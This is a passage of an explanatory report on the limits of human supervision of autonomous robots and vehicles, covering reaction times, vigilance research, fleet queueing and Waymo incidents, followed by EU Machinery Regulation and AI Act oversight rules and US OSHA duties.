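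Two seconds is fairly optimistic. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviews research on drivers who take back control from an automated car. Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. The robot would travel about 4 metres in that time. Drivers generally responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when busy with another task.

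A remote supervisor also has to wait for the picture to arrive and for the command to reach the robot. In *Advice, not control* (2026), the American robotaxi company Waymo gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its remote staff in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. The robot in the example would travel another 0.45 or 0.75 metres during the two-way delay. Waymo's remote staff respond to requests from the car but don't brake for it, so the delay matters less than it would to someone relying on a remote stop button.

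The intervention continues after the machine stops. Experts consulted for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) also listed steps for guiding the vehicle back to a safe state and returning control to it. The driverless forklift that killed a man in 2015 restarted by itself, without any such step.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Much of the thinking on this problem goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge argued that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave the operator to monitor the machine and do the parts the designers couldn't automate, which are the hardest.

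People are bad at that kind of monitoring. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep up their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Operators also lose track of the situation. In manually run plants, they sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time. Skills also fade, and a takeover requires more skill than usual because something unusual has gone wrong.

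If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, using more information, no amount of training will let the person check them as they happen. Bainbridge concludes that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task".

The remedy depends on how fast a failure develops. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. Manual shutdown is suitable only if the process can run safely for the minutes an operator may need to diagnose the problem. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the system. By this reasoning, a warehouse cart should stop itself. A surgical robot is a harder case because stopping it isn't always safe.

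Bainbridge was reasoning from other people's studies, and later experiments have tested parts of the argument with mixed results.

### Watching and double-checking

The half-hour limit comes from the psychologist Norman Mackworth, whose experiments in the 1940s started research on vigilance. According to Klein and Feltmate's *The vigilance decrement* (2025), Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline in vigilance, but that urging people to pay attention had no effect. Employers would therefore do better to rotate supervisors than to remind them to concentrate. Researchers still disagree about whether people on a long watch become worse at telling signals apart, become more reluctant to report them or stop looking.

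In a recent experiment, people's response times depended more on the wait between events than on how long they had been working. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, had 12 people check an autopilot's decisions on a simplified cockpit display for about 90 minutes. The decisions came 8 to 92 seconds apart. People responded roughly a quarter of a second more slowly after the longest waits than after the shortest, but they didn't become slower over the session. This second result offers limited reassurance about workplace supervision, because participants had a break halfway through and something to check about every 35 seconds, while a warehouse supervisor may wait all morning.

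A camera that detects inattention might help, but it would have to be more accurate than the one in this experiment. An algorithm used people's eye movements to predict whether their next response would be slow or fast, and its accuracy was at most 56%, compared with 50% for guessing.

People can also appear to be checking carefully when they aren't. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students searched pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and the others received boards on which a robot had supposedly already marked the defects. The marks were right for three rounds, but in the fourth, five defects were left unmarked. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of the five, while those checking after the robot found 3.3. Both groups took their time and uncovered almost all of each board.

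The robot missed about 5% of the defects. If the students had checked its work as well as they did when working alone, about 0.8% of defects would have got past both. The actual figure was about 1.8%. The students' checking still helped, but less than their solo performance would suggest, which matters to anyone who counts a human check as a second safety channel.

### Joining halfway through

A supervisor who answers a robot's question may have known about the situation for only a few seconds. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. No crash occurred. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the incident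 in its preliminary findings, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

The car was already in a fairly safe state before a human's answer led it to leave that state. The NTSB hadn't yet determined the probable cause, and its account doesn't include what the assistant could see. Four other vehicles had passed the bus by then, which might have suggested that the bus's signals were off. The car didn't reject the answer, although Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice.

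### Do people lose the skill?

The best recent evidence on fading skills comes from doctors who use AI image recognition to spot growths during colonoscopies, though the same concern applies to people who supervise robots. A Polish study, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI. The doctors found a type of precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their clinics began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% in the three months after. Other changes over those months, such as a different mix of patients, could explain some of the drop.

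A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors before, during and after they used AI, over 5,013 colonoscopies. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The trial can't rule out a smaller decline than the Polish study found, because its data are consistent with a fall to about 23%.

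So it is still unclear whether a few months of using AI makes doctors worse at spotting polyps without it. Neither study tested how well surgeons operate by hand after years of letting a robot do it, which is closer to what Bainbridge had in mind. Hospitals that buy more autonomous robots would be wise to schedule some manual operations or simulator practice anyway.

### Alerts and experience

A supervisor has much less watching to do when a robot calls for help. Jiang and colleagues tested a robot with a model that had learned from past interventions when to call for help. Twenty people, mostly novices, each supervised a four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area, while also checking a stream of pictures. Each person did this for ten minutes without alerts, ten with alerts from fixed rules (such as one for a robot that had barely moved for 12 seconds) and ten with alerts from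 the learned model.

| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Time from alert to recovery | – | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned alerts were better on nearly every measure, although the difference in recovery time could be due to chance. Even so, more than a third of the learned alerts didn't lead to useful help. Supervisors can free a stuck robot quickly, but a recovery time of eleven seconds is far too slow to prevent a collision.

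In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people the same recordings of a simulated robot running into problems in tunnels. Novices intervened significantly earlier than more experienced participants, who waited until closer to the point of failure to give the robot a chance to recover on its own. Waiting makes sense when the worst outcome is a stuck robot, but it could be dangerous when the robot is near people.

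### How many robots can one person supervise?

The usual estimate is called fan-out. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which credits it to Olsen and Goodrich (2003), gives it as:

*N = (NT + IT) / IT*

The neglect time (*NT*) is how long a robot can be left alone before its performance drops too far, and the interaction time (*IT*) is how long each intervention takes. If a robot can work alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, one person can supervise (9 + 1) / 1 = 10 robots, helping each in turn and returning to the first just as it needs attention again.

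Interaction time should include the time needed to understand the situation. In pilot tests for *FleetScape* (2026), a system for supervising drones, taking manual control of a drone took about 33 seconds, and understanding the situation took another 5. Studies have found practical limits on the number of robots per person similar to the one in the example. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* cites eight to twelve robots per person, and *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a simulated search task in which the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight.

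The formula assumes that robots need help one at a time, at regular intervals. With ten robots, the supervisor in the example is always busy, so a single early failure starts a queue. The table shows how long a robot waits on average for the supervisor. The middle row comes from a standard queueing model, in which actual times vary at random around averages of 9 minutes and 1 minute.

| When the robots need help | 5 robots | 10 robots |
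|---|---|---|
| At evenly spaced times | No wait | No wait |
| At random times | About 30 seconds | About 2 minutes |
| All at once | 2 minutes | 4.5 minutes |

If all ten robots fail together, the last one waits 9 minutes. When failures happen at random times, halving the number of robots cuts the average wait by about three-quarters, so a supervisor with some idle time isn't necessarily a waste of money.

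Low average workloads can hide this problem. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how much help one robot arm needed while learning each of four tasks, and estimated that ten such arms would take up 8.5% to 30.8% of an operator's time. According to the paper, these averages do not limit how many alerts arrive together or how long a robot waits.

Another person can help with the queue, but a supervisor who takes over a colleague's robots in the middle of an emergency may do worse with all the robots they now supervise. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), people became less accurate when the number of drones they supervised jumped sharply.

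### When the whole fleet asks at once

Robots in one fleet often share software, a network and a building, so they tend to run into problems at the same time. In December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion. The company eventually paused the service and instructed the cars to pull over.

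Two months later, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That can work if each car seldom asks for help. But if a tenth of the cars asked at the same moment and each answer took a minute, the last cars would wait about four minutes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, criticizes Waymo and six other companies for refusing to tell him how often their remote staff intervene. Without those figures, outsiders can't check how much spare capacity the assistants have.

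Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble in San Francisco looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right, since it is sensible for one car to ask for confirmation at a dark signal. Stanford CIS points out that some of the cars were also blocking one another. Assistants who dealt with each car separately could therefore have struggled to clear them in the right order. Delivery robots stuck in a hospital corridor could cause the same problem.

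### Does the supervisor only take the blame?

Critics argue that some supervisors have too little control to prevent an accident but can still be blamed for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Bainbridge made a similar point about operators whose work was very boring but carried great responsibility, and gave them no chance to keep up the skills it required. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but a supervisor may still react too slowly to prevent an accident.

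The criticism is persuasive when a supervisor has to catch a moving robot's mistakes. If the robot needs 0.9 metres to stop automatically but 3.75 metres when the supervisor presses the stop button, and the aisle is 2 metres wide, blaming the supervisor for being too slow makes little sense. A company that lists this supervisor as a safeguard in its risk assessment is relying on protection it doesn't have.

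People still contribute something. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that safety specialists too often treat human variability as a liability, although procedures and automation work only because people adapt them to circumstances. Some of the experiments support this. The students who checked the circuit boards less attentively still caught two-thirds of the defects the robot had missed. Jiang and colleagues restarted a simulated robot from 40 different points, once with help from a simulated user and once without, and the robot explored an average of 7.7 square metres more with help. In the live-rabbit experiment, a surgeon completed the operation that the robot couldn't.

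People seem to help most when they have enough time, the authority to act, a clear view of the situation and a narrow task. These conditions don't guarantee a good decision. In the school bus case, the car was stationary and the remote assistant had to answer a yes-or-no question, but gave the wrong answer.

An employer can test whether its supervisors have real control by staging a failure without warning and timing their response. Bainbridge advises against making the real system fail more often for this purpose, because operators then stop trusting it. A simulator or an announced programme of occasional drills would be better.

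### Where oversight works best

Researchers don't seem to have compared different kinds of oversight directly, so any ranking has to draw on separate pieces of evidence. Setting limits in advance is probably the best way for a person to prevent collisions. A manager can take an hour to decide where robots may drive and how fast, and the machine then enforces those limits in a fraction of a second. This protection can fail if someone later changes a limit without checking who depends on it, as happened in 2019 when the woman was pinned by a pallet of tiles. A second person should approve such changes and make sure the area is empty.

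Approving tasks also removes the time pressure. It suits rare, serious decisions, such as a planned cut that a surgeon can inspect on a screen. If a dispatcher has to approve 50 routine trips an hour, the approvals will probably become a habit, like checking boards that the robot has already marked.

Supervisors use their time better if they step in only when the robot requests help, provided it can recognise its own difficulty and wait safely. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) favours this approach for surgery, because the alternative is a surgeon who watches constantly and tries to predict the robot's next move. But a robot that is confidently wrong won't request help, and people will learn to ignore its requests if too many are false alarms.

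Stopping a whole fleet is useful when many robots share a fault, such as a bad software update. One person can stop them all at once, without diagnosing each robot or working through a queue of alerts. The robots still have to stop somewhere safe. In March 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis froze at once in Wuhan, China, some on elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). A fleet stop in a hospital would need to bring each robot to its own safe state, so that a delivery cart clears the fire door before it parks and a lifting robot lowers its patient before it stops.

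## What does EU law require of robot makers and human supervisors?

From 20 January 2027, EU law will require robot makers to build machines that protect people without relying on a human supervisor. Someone who supervises an autonomous mobile robot (AMR) from a control room may stop it, start it or send it to a safe position, but the robot's own safety functions must keep working whatever the supervisor orders. These rules are in the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, which covers most robots in factories and warehouses. The EU's AI Act has better-known rules on human oversight, but under a July 2026 amendment they will apply to machinery only indirectly, and they won't apply to medical robots until August 2028.

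### Makers, owners and exhibitors

The Machinery Regulation is a product law, so most of its duties fall on manufacturers. A manufacturer must assess the robot's risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and design the robot to meet the health and safety requirements in Annex III. The manufacturer must also document all this and attach the CE mark. A company that builds robots for its own use is also a manufacturer, so Amazon has these duties for any robots it builds for its own European warehouses.

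An employer who buys a robot can become its manufacturer by making a "substantial modification". This is a physical or digital change that the original maker didn't plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also call for certain extra protection, such as a new guard that requires changes to the safety control system. Retraining a robot's model on the employer's own images might qualify, but only if the robot then needed such protection.

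A 2006 directive applies until 20 January 2027. Robots that makers place on the market under it before that date can stay on sale, so for many years workplaces will have some robots made under the old rules and others made under the new ones.

The Machinery Regulation also has an exception for trade fairs and demonstrations, which matters for humanoids. Exhibitors may show a robot that doesn't comply with the Regulation if a visible sign makes this clear. They must still take "adequate measures" to protect people during the demonstration. The Regulation doesn't specify these measures, but after the kick at the show in Urumqi, a barrier beyond the robot's reach would be an obvious one.

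### Limits on learning and movement

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III to the Machinery Regulation, on control systems, prohibits changes to a machine's settings or rules that could create a hazard, whether the machine or an operator makes them, and even while the machine is learning. In the 2019 accident in which an automated guided vehicle pinned a worker with a pallet of tiles, someone had changed a forbidden area to "free". Under the regulation, the maker of such a vehicle would probably have to block that change until somebody had confirmed that the area was empty.

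Three further rules apply to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy. Such a machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, it must record data about its safety decisions, and people must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe.

The maker of a cart can apply the limit on movement fairly easily, by marking the permitted aisles on a map and having a safety controller stop the cart at their edge. The limit on tasks is harder to apply to a robot with a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes instructions in ordinary language. In one simulated test, a robot turned a burner on when told to turn it off. It stayed within its movement space and did something it had learned in training, so whether it went beyond its "defined task" depends on how the maker defined the task. Neither limit protects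 someone kneeling in an aisle where the robot is allowed to drive.

The Machinery Regulation doesn't explain how people should be able to correct the machine. One way would be to restore the previous software version, which a fleet operator might need to do after a bad update. It would be unrealistic to read the rule as a right to correct each movement as it happens.

The requirements in Annex III are mandatory, but if current technology can't fully meet any one of them, the maker has to come as close as possible. This could matter a good deal for learned models, because makers can rarely prove that such a model won't fail.

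### What robots have to record

Existing injury records rarely identify the software that a robot was running. The Machinery Regulation should make that software easier to identify, because every machine will need a log of the safety software versions uploaded after its sale. The AI Act has separate logging rules for high-risk AI systems, which require makers and users each to keep the logs they control.

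| Record | Which robots | How long it must last |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions and new versions of safety software | All machinery | 5 years after the upload |
| Data on safety decisions | Self-evolving machinery with software-based safety systems | 1 year after collection |
| Automatic event logs under the AI Act | Robots with high-risk AI to which the Act applies directly | At least 6 months |

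Suppose a maker uploads new safety software on 1 March 2028 and the robot injures someone on 1 June 2029. An authority that investigates in August 2030 could still find out which version the robot was running, because that log must be kept until March 2033. But the record of the safety system's decisions on the day of the accident may have been deleted, because it only had to be kept until 1 June 2030.

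The one-year record has other gaps. If a learned model only recognises pallets for the route planner and isn't part of a safety system, the robot doesn't have to store what that model detected before a collision. The Machinery Regulation also doesn't specify whether the record must include camera images. Without them, an investigator might learn that the safety system classified the path as clear but not be able to tell why it did so.

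Both machinery records exist "exclusively" to show a national authority, on request, that the machine complies. The Regulation therefore doesn't give an injured worker a right to see them, though liability law may.

### What a remote supervisor may do

Annex III has rules for "autonomous mobile machinery", which can travel and work safely without an operator's constant involvement. Section 3.2.4 requires these machines to have a supervisory function "where relevant". This function sends information to the supervisor, who can use it only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The supervisor must be able to see the machine's movement and working area, directly or on a screen, and the machine's protective devices must be working.

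Taken literally, these conditions apply to stopping the robot as well as starting it, so a supervisor whose screen went blank would also lose the remote stop, which would be odd. A sensible maker would have the robot stop automatically if the video feed fails.

The list of orders does not include steering. The Machinery Regulation treats someone who guides a machine by remote control as a driver, and different rules apply. For example, the machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control or if an expected signal doesn't arrive in time.

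The list also leaves out the kind of advice remote staff give Waymo's cars, such as whether a school bus has its signals on. Cars come under other laws, but a warehouse robot might send its supervisor a similar question. The robot's maker would have to argue that the supervisor's answer isn't an order, and whether it counts as one seems to be unsettled.

If the supervisory function isn't active, the machine must not be able to operate. No one has to watch it all the time, because the Regulation describes the surveillance as "non permanent", but a robot that loses its connection to the supervisor has to stop. Another rule requires that losing the connection doesn't create a hazard, so a robot carrying a heavy box can't just drop it.

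The supervisor must have a "complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, and the machine must alert the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations, including ones that are about to happen. Current technology may not be able to meet the alert requirement, because runtime monitors are least reliable in unfamiliar situations. The rules also set no limit on how many robots one person may supervise, although one person probably could not have a complete view of ten at once.

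Section 3.3 makes these weaknesses less dangerous. The robot's control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even when it is following a remote supervisor's orders. If the supervisor presses "start" while someone is in front of the robot, the robot must still protect that person. The robot must also work inside an enclosed zone or carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or both if the risk assessment shows that both are needed.

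Under the Machinery Regulation, emergency stops must be "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". A maker therefore can't leave out the scanner and rely on a person with a stop button instead. A machine may restart automatically only if this doesn't lead to a hazardous situation. The design of the driverless forklift that killed a man in 2015 falls short of this rule, because the forklift couldn't detect a person under its forks.

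### Attention and pace

Section 1.1.6 requires makers to reduce the operator's fatigue and stress as far as possible. One of its principles is "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which fits Bainbridge's argument that people can't stay attentive for long to a display that rarely changes. A robot designed to be safe only when someone watches a screen for a whole shift goes against this principle.

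Another principle is to avoid letting the machine set the work rate. This could be at least as important in warehouses where robots bring shelves to the workers. But makers only have to take these principles into account, and the employer usually sets the pace.

Where relevant, self-evolving robots must also tell operators what they are about to do and why, clearly enough for them to understand. An autonomous mobile robot might project its next turn onto the floor. Explaining why it is turning is harder if a single learned model converts camera images directly into movement.

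### Who checks the robot?

Most makers may assess their own robots. Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists the exceptions, two of which concern machine learning. One covers separately sold safety components that show "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and use machine learning to perform a safety function. The other covers machines with such systems built in. For both, the maker must use a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. The notified body can examine the design and a sample, audit the maker's quality system or check an individual machine.

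The *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets* (2026) from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery advise that only the built-in learning system needs outside assessment, which matches the wording of Annex I. If a humanoid uses a learned model to detect people, the notified body examines that detection system, but the maker may still assess the danger of the humanoid falling over. A learned policy that only moves boxes doesn't trigger an outside assessment because it doesn't perform a safety function, even though it could hit somebody with a box.

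### The dispute over "self-evolving behaviour"

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". The term can be read narrowly, to cover only systems that keep learning after they are sold, or broadly, to also cover models that stopped learning before the sale.

Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* favours the broad reading, on the grounds that the rules concern a system's capacity to adapt and not just when it learns. According to a longer article by Intertek (2025), the vast majority of AI systems in use keep fixed parameters after deployment. The narrow reading would therefore cover a few unusual robots, while the broad one could cover most robots with a learned safety function. Intertek is a testing company, so it stands to gain if more products need outside assessment.

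The wording seems to favour the narrow reading. Annex III requires makers to consider hazards that could arise during a machine's life from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour, and a frozen model doesn't evolve. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* treats self-evolving behaviour and machine-learned safety functions as two separate properties. A frozen model can have only the second, so it would fall outside the rule if the rule requires both.

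The purpose of the rule supports the opposite conclusion. A frozen model that misses a kneeling worker is as dangerous as one that is still learning, and its maker finds it just as hard to prove that such misses are rare enough.

Even on the narrow reading, some frozen models would need outside assessment. If a company sells an AI camera as a separate device for detecting people, the camera falls into another category in Annex I. The company may then assess the camera without an outside body only if it follows harmonised standards (European standards that the Commission has officially recognised) covering all the relevant requirements. According to the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), participants at the April 2026 meeting worried that existing standards only partly cover the new requirements, especially on AI. The dispute therefore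 matters most when a robot maker trains its own detector and builds it into the robot, because on the narrow reading no outside assessment would be required.

Official guidance hasn't settled the question. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, updated on 11 November 2026, the Commission's expert group has approved four chapters of a new official guide, covering cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. The drafting group hadn't fully approved the chapter on AI safety functions, and the chapter on autonomous mobile machines was also unfinished. The official guide won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

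Progress may have been slow partly because the problem looked small. The European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025) records a standards representative as saying that AI-based safety systems didn't appear to be used in many machines. That may soon be out of date, because Agility's Digit 5, which relies on AI to detect people, is due to ship in 2027. A cautious maker of a similar robot would go to a notified body without waiting for the argument to end.

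### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. It will apply directly to AI in many medical robots, and the Commission has to write matching requirements for machinery.

Under the first three paragraphs, oversight should prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after other precautions. It has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The maker can build it into the system, specify measures for the user to put in place, or do both.

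The fourth paragraph lists what the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The examples here are invented.

| Point | The overseer must be able to | Example with a surgical robot |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems | The surgeon knows that the model has seen few patients with scarring |
| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | The surgeon checks a planned cut even after fifty good ones |
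| (c) | Interpret its output correctly | The screen shows which duct the model has identified |
| (d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The surgeon rejects the plan and operates by hand |
| (e) | Intervene or stop it, so that it halts in a safe state | The robot keeps holding a clamped artery when it stops |

The fifth paragraph requires two people to verify certain biometric identifications, so it has little to do with robots.

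Point (e) is probably the most useful for robots, because it requires a stop that leaves the machine in a safe state. Point (b) is weaker, because knowing about over-reliance doesn't necessarily prevent it. Since nobody can reverse a cut, a supervisor can only override a plan before the robot carries it out.

Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't require a person to approve every action, and it doesn't specify reaction times. A maker could therefore give the supervisor a clear screen and a good stop button but too little time to use them. Other parts of the Act require the system to be accurate and robust, which matters more when a failure takes less than a second.

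### Duties of employers and hospitals

Article 26 of the AI Act covers "deployers", the organisations that use a high-risk system. A hospital that uses a high-risk robot will have to follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the hospital controls the input data, it will also have to make sure it is relevant and representative enough.

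The hospital must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls. If the hospital has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the maker and the authorities. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

The requirement that human supervisors have authority is easy to overlook. If a hospital asks a technician to watch a robot but expects them to get a manager's permission before stopping it, the hospital probably hasn't met its duty, even if the technician is well trained.

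### What changed in July 2026

Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk rules apply directly to AI in products covered by a Section A law. For products covered by a Section B law, most of those rules don't apply directly, and the law itself has to include similar requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

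The legislators reasoned that applying both laws to machinery might lead to overlaps. According to PlasticPortal's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*, the German machinery manufacturers' association VDMA had also asked them to prevent "burdensome double regulation". The laws do overlap, since both require makers to assess risks, document their designs and arrange for certain records to be kept.

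The July 2026 amendment requires the Commission to add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission must do this through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers from the legislators. The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, quality management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. Until harmonised standards for AI in machinery are available, makers can rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards.

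These requirements will apply only to high-risk AI systems. For machinery, that classification depends partly on whether the law requires an outside assessment, so the dispute over "self-evolving behaviour" also affects how many robots the requirements will cover.

The Commission will also have to reconcile two approaches to supervision. Article 14 of the AI Act lets the overseer override a system's output, while the Machinery Regulation lets a remote supervisor only stop or start the machine or move it to safety. One solution would be to count a remote stop as an override and leave finer corrections to someone beside the robot.

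*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection for machinery as moved, not dropped. That seems fair for makers' duties, if the Commission meets its deadline. Trade unions objected to the change, and workers could lose protection, because the list of rules that the delegated acts must reflect leaves out the deployers' duties in Article 26.

If machinery had stayed in Section A, an employer using a forklift with high-risk AI to detect people would have had to keep its logs, tell workers before using it, and assign trained people with authority to oversee it. The delegated acts will require the manufacturer to make the forklift suitable for human oversight, but the amendment doesn't require those acts to place any duties on the employer.

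General workplace law fills part of this gap. EU employers already have to assess risks, train workers and consult them about new technology, though these duties weren't written with AI logs in mind. The Machinery Regulation also lets countries add rules to protect people who use machines, as long as those rules don't require changes to the machines that conflict with the Regulation.

The AI Act still applies directly to some software that manages workers. A warehouse system that monitors workers' performance or allocates tasks based on their individual behaviour can be high-risk in its own right, and the Act's rules for such systems apply from 2 December 2027. An employer could therefore have more specific duties for software that measures a worker's pace than for a forklift that could injure that worker.

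### Medical robots

Medical device law remains in Section A, so the AI Act's high-risk rules will apply directly to many medical robots from 2 August 2028. The rules cover a robot's AI if it is a safety component or is itself a medical device, and the device needs an outside assessment, as surgical robots normally do. A robot without AI, whose every movement the surgeon controls, isn't covered.

Under the new text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an AI system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, so a maker can't avoid the rules by calling it a convenience. A model that chooses where to cut would clearly qualify as a safety component.

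In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving medical device law to Section B as well, as part of a wider revision of that law. The July 2026 amendment didn't make this change. If the proposal becomes law, medical robots will be treated like machinery, and hospitals' duties under Article 26 could likewise cease to apply.

The AI Act's requirements for medical robots may become lighter even without that move. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where other product laws give equal or better protection, so that particular AI Act requirements can be limited. The July 2026 amendment allows such limits for Article 14 but not for Article 26.

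Another exemption lets a maker keep selling a robot model without meeting the new rules if it lawfully sold at least one unit before 2 August 2028 and does not significantly change the design. This gives makers a reason to launch early and then avoid major improvements. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include robots in some public hospitals, must still comply by 2 August 2030.

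Robots that keep learning could need a new assessment after each change. According to Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, official guidance recommends that if the AI Act doesn't treat changes the maker planned in advance as substantial, they shouldn't count as new changes under medical device law. The law firm welcomes this but warns that notified bodies tend to be stricter in practice.

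### The position on 5 December 2026

| Type of robot | Law now | From 20 January 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory arm that repeats a taught path | 2006 Machinery Directive | Machinery Regulation, usually with the maker's own assessment | No AI requirements |
| Warehouse AMR or hospital delivery robot with a conventional safety scanner | 2006 Machinery Directive | Machinery Regulation, including the rules on remote supervisors | New AI requirements only if it contains high-risk AI |
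| Mobile robot or humanoid with a learned safety function | 2006 Machinery Directive | Machinery Regulation, with outside assessment if the system is "self-evolving" | New AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation if the system is high-risk |
| Surgical robot without AI | Medical device law | No change | No AI requirements |
| Surgical or rehabilitation robot with high-risk AI | Medical device law | No change | AI Act applies directly, including Articles 14 and 26, unless the model was already on sale and hasn't changed significantly |
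| Care robot | Medical device law if it has a medical purpose, otherwise usually the 2006 Machinery Directive | Medical device law or the Machinery Regulation | AI Act directly if it is a medical device with high-risk AI, otherwise as for other machinery |

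## What do the United States, Britain and Asian countries require?

In the United States, a company can sell an AI-driven warehouse robot without a federal safety regulator's approval, and no federal workplace standard is specific to robots. Most surgical robots, however, need FDA authorisation. Britain, China, South Korea and Japan also rely mainly on general workplace law, which leaves much of the safety work to employers. South Korea's AI law explicitly requires human oversight, though its list of "high-impact" uses includes medical devices but not ordinary warehouse robots.

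### American workplaces

The US workplace regulator, OSHA, lists no standard specifically for robotics. It relies on general rules, above all the general duty clause of a 1970 law. This clause requires employers to provide workplaces "free from recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

The word "recognized" could matter for AI. A moving arm is a well-known crushing hazard, whatever software controls it. But if a learned model fails only when a worker in a dark coat kneels beside a dark pallet, an employer might argue that nobody in the industry knew about that danger. The argument would be weaker if a fence or an ordinary scanner would have prevented the accident.

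Two more specific rules cover most accidents with robot arms. The machine-guarding rule requires employers to keep people away from dangerous moving parts. According to Control Design, the guarding can't rely on employees' skill or attentiveness, so a supervisor watching a screen would be a poor substitute for a fence. The lockout rule requires employers to lock off a machine's power before anyone services it. They may restore power briefly for a test, but only after moving people out of the area. Moving people out would have protected the worker who died in 2018 while inside a robot's cell watching a test cycle.

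EHS Today's *Robot Safety* (2018) cites lawyers at Seyfarth Shaw who said OSHA was reluctant to treat a programmable logic controller as equal to a guard or a lockout, because software errors and electrical interference can defeat the controller. If OSHA still takes that view, the owner of a robot that detects people with a learned model will probably still have to follow the lockout rule.

These duties fall on employers. When a lawyer asked OSHA how a manufacturer should design machines to meet its rules, the agency replied that giving such advice would not be appropriate (OSHA, 2021). It added that employers must ensure the products they use are safe, and may have to check them against industry standards. A warehouse manager can check that a robot has a scanner and a stop button, but it is much harder to check how often the robot's AI model fails to detect a kneeling person, because the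 maker usually has the test results.

### The weight of a voluntary standard

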